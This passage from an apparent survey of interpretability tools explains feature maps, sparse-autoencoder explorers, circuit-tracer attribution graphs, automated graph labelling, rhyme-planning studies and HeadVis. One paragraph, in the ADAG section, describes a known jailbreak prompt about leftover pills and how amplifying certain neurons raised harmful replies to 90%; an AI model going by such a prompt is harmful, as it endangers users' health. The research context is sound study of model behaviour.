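A map would still be misleading even if every description were perfect. Suppose four descriptions are equally different from one another, so that all six distances between them are 1. Three of them fit on a page as the corners of a triangle, but no point on the page is at distance 1 from all three corners. Arranging the four in a square makes the two diagonals 1.41 times as long as the sides. Thousands of vectors with hundreds of dimensions cause far more of these conflicts.

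HUMAP and most other feature maps rely on UMAP, which prioritises keeping near neighbours together. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against treating the distances between clusters on such maps as real distances, and notes that a cluster on the map may not exist in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites evidence from genomics that UMAP and a related method, t-SNE, often misrepresent neighbourhoods as well as clusters.

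*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) compared 54 UMAP maps of the same 100 cities. A city's ten nearest neighbours on the map and its ten nearest in the original data had a corrected overlap of only 0.52–0.60. The overlap could be quite different for a map of features, but a user should check a feature's neighbours in the original space before concluding they are related.

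### ConceptViz: from a query to a check

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz* for people who have a concept in mind but don't know which feature or layer to look at. It covers 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each. In one of the paper's examples, a user types "plant" and accepts a more specific query that GPT-4o suggests. ConceptViz compares the query with every feature's description. It then ranks the layers three times, by how many of the top 10, top 100 and top 1,000 matches they contain, and averages each layer's three ranks.

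The user chooses layer 4, whose map highlights the matching features, and opens feature 983, "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz then ranks the feature's example passages by how strongly they activate the feature and, separately, by how similar they are to the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. One passage that uses "plant" to mean a factory activates the feature strongly but is not very similar to the description, so the feature responds at least partly to the word "plant" itself.

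The user also steers the feature on a prompt about a beautiful garden. Raising it produces more mentions of plants, and suppressing it produces fewer. This is weaker evidence than the factory passage, because a text about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway. A prompt about an industrial town would have been a better test of which sense of "plant" the feature promotes. The paper's other example includes a more demanding test. A feature that seemed to be about superheroes fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so the user concluded that it was specific to entertainment franchises.

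The initial search still relies on descriptions, so a badly described feature may never become a candidate. ConceptViz partly addresses this by letting users select a token in their own text and see which other features fire on it. Kim and colleagues consider the tool effective for targeted exploration but unsuited to finding unknown failures, because the user has to start with a concept.

### Curated concepts

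In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) question whether mapping every feature is useful, since many are of low quality. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts and keeps only features whose descriptions are similar enough to one of those concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another has 1,683 academic topics.

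Unlike Concept Explorer, it then positions the features by their own directions in the model. A wrong description can still bring in an irrelevant feature or leave out a relevant one, but it can't change a feature's position.

The tool shows a UMAP map next to a graph made with the ball mapper algorithm. The algorithm covers the features with overlapping balls of a fixed radius, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. Suppose four features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the radius is 1.5. A ball centred on 0 contains the first two features, a ball centred on 2 contains the second and third, and a ball centred on 9 contains only the last. The first two balls share a feature, so the graph links them and leaves the third unconnected. The links are based on distances in the original space, so drawing the graph in two dimensions doesn't change them.

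The two displays sometimes differ. Two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP separates them. In the model's middle layers, UMAP shows the everyday concepts as two large clusters, while the graph shows several smaller ones. Yan and colleagues take the smaller clusters as a sign of specialisation that UMAP doesn't show. But by default the tool shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features, which could itself break up large groups.

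The descriptions are a problem here too. A search for "fox" returns features about Fox News in many layers, and their nearest neighbour is a feature for wolves. These features may also respond to the animal without their descriptions mentioning it, or the two meanings may be close together in the model. Testing the features on a few sentences about foxes in Neuronpedia's test box would help settle this.

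### SAEfarer: ranking by predictions and errors

SAEfarer, a notebook tool that Kerrigan and colleagues developed for text classifiers, ranks features instead of mapping them. Users of a classifier have a clear reason to prefer some features to others, because they want to know what leads the model to a label and where it goes wrong. The main example is a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

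For each feature, SAEfarer finds every article in which at least one token activates it, then compares the articles' true labels with the model's predictions in a confusion matrix. Suppose a feature fires in 50 articles, with these invented results:

| True label | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
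| Business | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Sci/Tech | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

A user who wants to know why the model mistakes Sci/Tech articles for Business selects those two labels, and the feature scores 12/50, or 24%. The user can also choose broader settings. The score for all articles wrongly predicted as Business is 13/50, or 26%, and the score for errors of any kind is 15/50, or 30%. SAEfarer calculates the same percentage for every feature and sorts them. With two more invented features, the ranking for Sci/Tech articles mistaken for Business might look like this:

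| Rank | Feature | Articles in which it fires | Sci/Tech predicted as Business | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | A (the matrix above) | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 | B | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Feature C ranks first because of a single article, although feature B appears in far more of the errors. SAEfarer also shows how often each feature fires, so a careful user can notice this, but the score doesn't account for that frequency.

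The score also gives weak and strong activations equal weight. One feature's strongest activations were about nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones were about international conflict in general, so its percentages mix the two. A plot on the feature's page helps by showing how the model's average probability for each label changes with the feature's activation. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving strong activations more weight in future rankings.

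They also acknowledge that the rankings show only correlation. A feature for company names might rank highly because articles about technology companies are hard to classify, even if the model doesn't use the feature. To test this, the user could ablate the feature on the 12 misclassified articles and see whether the predictions change to Sci/Tech.

### What the user studies found

Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability. After a tutorial and some practice, each student had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier, focusing on how its features related to its predictions and errors. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear, but it was not obvious how to sort by error rate.

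Several students asked to see whole articles instead of short excerpts. For some features with high error rates, the model's errors seemed reasonable given the excerpts, and without the full article the students couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. A feature may also respond differently when a user copies an excerpt into the test box, because the model no longer has the rest of the article as context.

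The students also wanted to study several features at once. Most asked for a list of all the features active on a given text, which Neuronpedia's prompt search provides. Some wanted to find groups of features that fire together. Others doubted the features themselves, which were sometimes hard to interpret or did not respond to test sentences as expected. One student called SAEfarer "a nice tool" but thought the quality of the autoencoders would limit it.

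Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students, three of whom had experience in explainability research. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and check a feature for a concept of their choice. They rated ten statements about the tool from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for wanting to use the tool again. One student complained that the map did not always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and that steering could take several attempts to produce anything useful.

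These studies are useful for finding faults in an interface, but they provide little evidence about whether the tools work. The five SAEfarer students gave usability scores of 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100. The average is 79, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 88, even assuming the students were a random sample of likely users. More importantly, a user can enjoy a tool and still reach wrong conclusions with it. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions, and neither study had a comparison group using Neuronpedia or a plain list of features. Only a controlled test could show whether the tools lead to better hypotheses.

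Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with only three experts, but they did compare the results with an automatic baseline. All three experts found the tool's chart of the classifier's progress effective. Yet their individual sessions, including the labels that the classifier filled in, scored 0.37–0.41 on the accuracy measure that weights the five categories equally, while fixed thresholds with no human judgement scored 0.36. Pooling the experts' work raised the score to 0.62, mostly because it replaced the classifier's labels with judgements made by hand. The studies of ConceptViz and SAEfarer would not have detected a similar gap between what users thought of the tool and what they achieved with it.

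## The circuit-tracer graph explorer

Maps and rankings help a user choose features, but they don't show how features work together to produce an answer. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt and one next token. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 with graphs of its own models, but outsiders had no public code for making new ones. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, then wrote an open-source library called circuit-tracer. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built it into the site. The library and the Neuronpedia version both came out on 29 May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). By mid-June, users had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

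### From a prompt to a graph

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". Circuit-tracer runs the model on the prompt and records what enters and leaves each MLP. Transcoders then split each MLP's computation into features. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the program adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoders' output as an error node. Researchers call the result a local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a full replacement model uses the transcoders' output without this correction.

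On this one prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, but it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

The program also fixes the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to the earlier ones, and the factors that normalise the size of the vectors. Every direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation $a_s$ times its effect per unit of activation, $w_{s\to t}$:

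$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 3 at the word "Dallas" and writes in the direction (1, 0.5). An attention head at "is" attends to "Dallas" with a fixed weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged. A later feature that promotes "Austin" reads the residual stream with weights (0.8, 0.4). Each unit of Texas activation adds 0.5 × (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 to the later feature's input, so the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The later feature's total input, before its own threshold, is the sum of all its incoming edges:

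| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature, at "Dallas" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital-city feature, at "is" | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error node | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass through the model gives every edge into a node. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. By default, the program includes the fewest next tokens that cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a user can't trace a path back past one.

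### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program removes most of the graph before displaying it. It first estimates each node's influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. It takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that the weights of the edges entering each node add up to 1. If an Austin-promoting feature supplies 75% of the input to the "Austin" logit, and a Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to the Austin-promoting feature, the Texas feature has an influence of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 along this path. The program adds up each node's influence along all paths to the output.

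It then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total. If five nodes had 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the first three. The defaults are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, according to the library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI's *circuit-tracer*).

With their own default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically pruned about nine in ten nodes, while the behaviour explained fell by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruning can also hide a real step in the computation if the model spreads it over many features that each have little influence.

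### The Dallas prompt in the interface

The interface has four panes. The first shows the graph, with the prompt at the bottom and the possible next tokens at the top. The second lists the strongest edges into and out of the selected node, and the third is a small version of a feature page. The user builds a simplified diagram in the fourth.

A user might click "Austin" and follow its strongest inputs. Some are features at the last word, "is", that promote the names of capital cities. Others lead back to "Dallas", where several features respond to Texas, although the prompt never names the state. Ctrl-clicking a feature pins it to the fourth pane. Holding G while clicking several features merges them into a supernode, which the user can label.

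The graph's web address stores all these choices. The address that Hanna and colleagues give for their Dallas graph includes a Texas supernode of six features, all at the word "Dallas" and spread between layers 4 and 20. The address also includes supernodes for "capital" (five features), "state" (two), capital cities (four) and prepositions before a place name (two).

Many older descriptions on Neuronpedia miss what a feature promotes. Lin gives the example of a feature described as "citation numbers", even though the token after its strongest activation was "8" in every sampled passage. A newer method that also uses the following token describes the feature as "say 8". This is Neuronpedia's default method for the later layers of its Gemma graphs.

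The supernodes suggest that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas. If it had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, suppressing the Texas group should make little difference. Neuronpedia added a steering button for such tests in August 2025, and Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, shows three of them:

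| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

The second result is the most informative. Without Texas, the model still names a state capital, but names New York's, so the two steps seem at least partly separate. Lin considers this strong evidence but not proof.

Hanna and colleagues ran a more precise version of the swap. They made a second graph, for Oakland, and found its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, changes this large provide little evidence of how much the model normally relies on the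 features.

The finished diagram also leaves out most of the measured influence on the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculated that only 30% of the influence from the prompt's words to the output flows through the features in Neuronpedia's human-annotated Dallas diagram. The Texas step may well be real even so.

The same procedure works on longer outputs. Gemma 2 2B continues the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". Hanna and colleagues found separate groups for basketball and for Spanish. When they reversed the Spanish group at every position, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball.

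### Graphs that include attention

In the Dallas graph, an edge can run from a Texas feature at "Dallas" to a feature at "is" because an attention head carried the information across. The graph doesn't show why the head attended to "Dallas", because the program fixed the attention pattern in advance. A word therefore looks unimportant in the graph if it matters mainly by directing attention, as "National" may in the acronym prompt.

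The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University addressed this with "complete replacement models", which Neuronpedia added in April 2026. These models combine transcoders with interpretable attention units called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention), according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. LORSA units appear as triangles in the graph, while transcoder features remain circles. Lin and colleagues explain that when a user selects a triangle, the interface lists the features that contributed most to which position it attends to, both individually and in pairs. Each pair has one feature at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. In the Dallas prompt, one pair might be a feature at "is" that calls for a place name and a Texas feature at "Dallas".

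This fills an important gap, but so far Neuronpedia generates such graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The extra units are also trained approximations, like the transcoders.

### A trace of one run

In August 2025, Neuronpedia published a joint review of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. The open models were smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their mechanisms were often less interesting.

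The review describes graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find the general algorithm, researchers have to compare graphs for many related prompts and work out what the computations share.

Transcoders can also split up structure that many prompts share. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover the helix. Instead, they contain features that act like lookup-table entries, each for certain combinations of inputs. A transcoder can therefore match the model's output on each prompt and still give a misleading picture of how the model organises numbers.

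A graph explains why the model gave one answer but not why it didn't give another, because the suppressing edges that mattered are hard to pick out. The review also found that in many cases so much influence came from error nodes that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits at all. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input words instead of to error nodes, so a score of 0.77 means that 23% comes from error nodes.

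Better transcoders raise the replacement score. In the review's tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. One fine-tuning run brought the imitation's predictions closer to the model's, reducing the KL divergence between their output probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

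The main obstacle to using cross-layer transcoders is the compute and storage needed to train them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that makes training more practical for academic groups. They trained about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and compression cut the storage for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. The library uses circuit-tracer to compute graphs and has its own interface, where users can group features and intervene on a whole group. It also keeps attention fixed.

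A more radical solution is to train a model that doesn't need transcoders. OpenAI's Python model, whose weights are mostly zero, has few enough connections to draw directly, and Neuronpedia's viewer shows its actual connections. The selected MLP neuron appears in the middle, with vertical lines for the residual-stream channels it reads and writes. Other neurons that use the same channels appear at the sides with their descriptions. The viewer covers only the MLPs.

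A related site, Weightpedia, examines single weights. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code, and look at samples with large, medium and small effects. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters. This is a much stricter standard than giving it a plausible label, but they apply it to a small model designed to be interpretable.

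### Having a language model label the graph

Labelling a graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours, which rules out studying thousands of prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the work to GPT-5 mini. It first describes each feature from five example passages and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then groups the features in three stages:

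1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the model's three likeliest next tokens, and proposes named supernodes.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a supernode or leaves it out.
3. It merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions distinguish a feature that represents Texas from one that promotes the word "Texas". Labelling costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features and 60 cents for a graph of about 585.

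Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had labelled for circuit-tracer. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten described features belonged to it. In the other, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct passages | Features per supernode |
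|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from the same kind of short descriptions that the judge then read. A person may have grouped two features because of their place in the graph, which the descriptions don't mention. The wrong answers also came from features that the labeller had left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the ungrouped ones may have belonged. The second test uses actual passages and is fairer, and on it the human and GPT-5 mini groups did about equally well. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored 72.0% and GPT-5 mini's scored 70.9%.

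The researchers then wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the unnamed state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed suitable features in the pruned graph, and in the last, the graph had none. Switching these supernodes off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This is good evidence that the labels identified parts of the model that affect its answers, though on a task whose mechanism researchers already knew.

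### A thousand graphs, two worth a look

For an unfamiliar task, Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 scored each labelled graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the scores to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

In one example, Gemma 2 2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the passage never mentions water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the words may activate river features without any plan. Suppressing the river features would show whether they make "Fork" more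 likely, but not whether the model was planning to name a particular river.

The other passage was about an animated film and ended by saying that it won "the Academy Award for Best". The model predicted "Animated", and its graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, so the model seems to have promoted several continuations in parallel.

Two in a thousand may be an acceptable yield if nobody has to read the rest. But the researchers didn't check a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so it is unclear how many interesting ones GPT-5.4 missed.

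The method did badly on arithmetic. Earlier work found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for about 200 additions, and only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named individual digits or signs, and others were as vague as "numeric context". Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test. A high score therefore shows that a group is coherent, but not that it explains anything. The same caution applies to the comparison with human labels.

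### Grouping by causes and effects

Two other methods group the units in a graph by their behavior instead of their descriptions. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the model's own MLP neurons and a set of related prompts. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. They call these two lists of contributions the neuron's attribution profile.

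Neurons belong together if both lists are similar. To combine the two cosine similarities, $u$ for inputs and $v$ for outputs, Arora and colleagues set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

If two neurons have $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.6$, the result is 0.72. If both respond to "Dallas" but one raises the logit for "Austin" and the other lowers it, $u$ might be 0.9 and $v$ −0.8. The result is then 0, so the two neurons are unlikely to end up in the same group. A plain average would be 0.05, and this difference adds up over many pairs. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects when the harmonic mean was used, compared with 14–20% for three standard clustering methods.

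Language models then describe each group's causes and effects separately, and other models score the descriptions by simulation. On eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt, an expert's descriptions of the causes scored 0.779 on average and the language model's 0.774. For the effects, the expert's descriptions scored 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. The language model had an advantage because Arora and colleagues took the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

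They ran the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group of features labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", as in Lin's demonstration. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" only to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching features off is a gentler intervention than multiplying them by −4, and the result suggests that Llama has other ways of reaching the answer.

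ADAG has also produced a less familiar result, for a known jailbreak prompt that complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and can lead the model to recommend taking them all at once. In the researchers' tests, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the share of harmful replies to 90%. A reader of the prompt might have guessed that "pills" triggers caution, but probably not that an insult has such a large effect. Arora and colleagues found both groups by comparing some 150 variants of the prompt, which a graph for a single prompt doesn't allow.

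### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo test each feature on four or five new sentences, written by a language model to resemble the original prompt but vary its concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is" and could be mistaken for a detector of that word. On the new sentences it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles, which are detecting a single word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relation, and promoting a word. Users can see which rule produced a label.

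For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, and 53% of the influence flowed through them, compared with 30% for the human diagram. This is not a fair comparison, because the human diagram has only 21 features. The swap tests are more useful. Birardi and Paulo took the other 49 states one at a time, suppressed the features for that state and amplified those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin in 40 cases with the program's Texas supernodes, 38 with the human ones, six with the graph's most influential features and none with random features.

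They repeated the swaps on other subjects, again comparing the supernodes with random features from the same layers:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

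A swap counted as a success if it worked with any of seven combinations of supernodes, and the program retried failures at other steering strengths. The random features were tested the same way, so the gap is convincing. But a Neuronpedia user who tries one combination at one strength should expect to fail more often. The low rates for products and paintings could come from the labels, the graphs or the transcoders, and those questions have no human labels for comparison.

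Patel and colleagues' method is the simplest of the three and can run on any single graph, but it depends most on the descriptions. ADAG and probe prompting take more computation but produce groups more clearly connected to behaviour. All three have done best on questions with one hidden step, which are also the questions whose answers the researchers knew in advance.

### Do models plan their rhymes?

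The August 2025 review says that graphs "offer circuit hypotheses", and Patel and colleagues also treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. Their example is poetry. In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs and steering to argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme of a couplet at the line break, before writing any of the second line. This hypothesis predicts that interventions at the line break should change the rhyme far more than interventions elsewhere. Four studies from 2026 have examined it in open models.

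*What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar and colleagues, divides planning into two parts. The model has to represent the rhyme at the end of the first line, and that representation has to lead it to choose words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. The researchers report evidence of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read rhyme information from a model's activations, using 1,000 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another 200 for validation. In larger models, the probes did much better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at the positions that followed. The difference was clear only in these models, and within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only in the largest. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

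Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder graphs again in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), and found a different mechanism in Qwen3-14B. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "stayed" and the second in "laid". Features for "rhymes with -ayed" are active at the end of the first line. Halfway through the second line, features for the approaching end of a line become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme features forward. This circuit requires the model to store a sound early on, but not to have chosen a word.

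The most direct test is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeated Anthropic's intervention on open models with open cross-layer transcoders. The line break had no effect on the rhyme in any combination tested, and features that anticipate a rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. The results were also very sensitive to the experiment's settings. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and the original study did not report which strength it used. In one case, replacing a single steered feature changed the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, so it reflected the transcoder more than the model.

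These results count against a general claim that language models plan rhymes at the line break, but they don't refute the finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An open model may store its plan elsewhere, or in a form that its transcoder misses, since the test covered only features that write a rhyme word. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the original experiment in full, because the model and its 30-million-feature transcoder are private.

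## HeadVis and attention heads

In the rhyme circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found, attention heads carry the sound of the first line to the end of the second. Most attribution graphs fix the attention patterns in advance, so they can't show why a head attends to one token and not another. In May 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, an explorer for studying heads one at a time. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to investigate four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with varying success.

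### Why heads are harder to display

A feature has one activation per token, so a feature page can shade the tokens in a passage. An attention head has a weight from each token to itself and to every earlier token. In a passage of 128 tokens, that makes 8,256 weights, compared with 128 activations for a feature.

Even all these attention weights, which come from the QK circuit, don't show what information the head's OV circuit copies. Two heads could have identical attention patterns but copy different information.

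Heads are also high-rank. An MLP neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so a short description of each might be enough. A head instead multiplies the vector at the attending token by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at the attended token by another matrix to get a key. The attention score depends on their dot product:

$$s = \frac{(W_Q\,x_q)\cdot(W_K\,x_k)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the query and the key. In GPT-2 small it is 64, so the score is a sum of 64 products, and a pair of tokens can score highly for many unrelated reasons. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output can point in many directions, depending on what it copies.

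Earlier tools mostly displayed the attention weights for a single text. BertViz, introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), lets users select a token and see which tokens it attends to. It also has views of the whole model and of single neurons. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted the queries and keys from 200 sentences together, adjusting them so that a query usually lies near the keys it attends to. All 144 heads of BERT or GPT-2 small fit on one screen. This view showed that many GPT-2 heads direct most of their attention to the first token of the text. The plots leave out what a head copies, and they reduce many dimensions to two or three. One expert who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust what it displayed.

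### The views in HeadVis

HeadVis starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the layer or one of several metrics. One metric, the induction score, concerns induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies the name forward. The score is a head's average attention on pairs like this in ordinary text. Heads with extreme values on a metric are often interpretable, so the plot helps users quickly choose which heads to examine first.

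The main view shows passages from a dataset, with each token shaded by its largest attention weight on any other token. Hovering over a token shows which tokens it attends to. Pressing T changes the shading to show how much attention each token receives. According to Anthropic's *headvis*, the tool's code repository, the passages come in ten groups from weakest to strongest, so users can look beyond the top examples. The shading ignores the first token, which would otherwise dominate the display for heads that mostly attend to it. Separate lists rank tokens by the average attention they give or receive.

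Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis takes the token pairs for which a head's output is largest and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately along these directions. Clusters in the plots suggest that the head has several jobs. Luger and colleagues use the plots to form hypotheses but not to test them, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score, and two jobs may differ only in dimensions that the plot omits.

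With a live server, users can also type their own text and see how the head attends. The server also computes attributions for any pair of tokens the user selects.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The attribution method comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A dictionary can rewrite the vector at each token as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums turns the attention score into a sum over pairs, with one feature $i$ from the attending token and one feature $j$ from the attended token:

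$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and the formula leaves out the scaling by $\sqrt{n}$. HeadVis lists the largest terms with a description of each feature.

Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions visits to Aunt Mary Sue and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". With invented numbers, the attributions from the second "Mary" to "Sue" might look like this:

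| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary", at "Sue" | "Name of an aunt or uncle", at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The four terms add up to 5.3, and Kamath and colleagues found that nearly all of this comes from two of them. The head attends to "Sue" partly because it follows an earlier "Mary" and partly because both tokens belong to an aunt's name. No single pair of directions could reproduce this pattern, so its rank is at least two.

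OV attributions similarly split the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended token and one that the head writes at the attending token.

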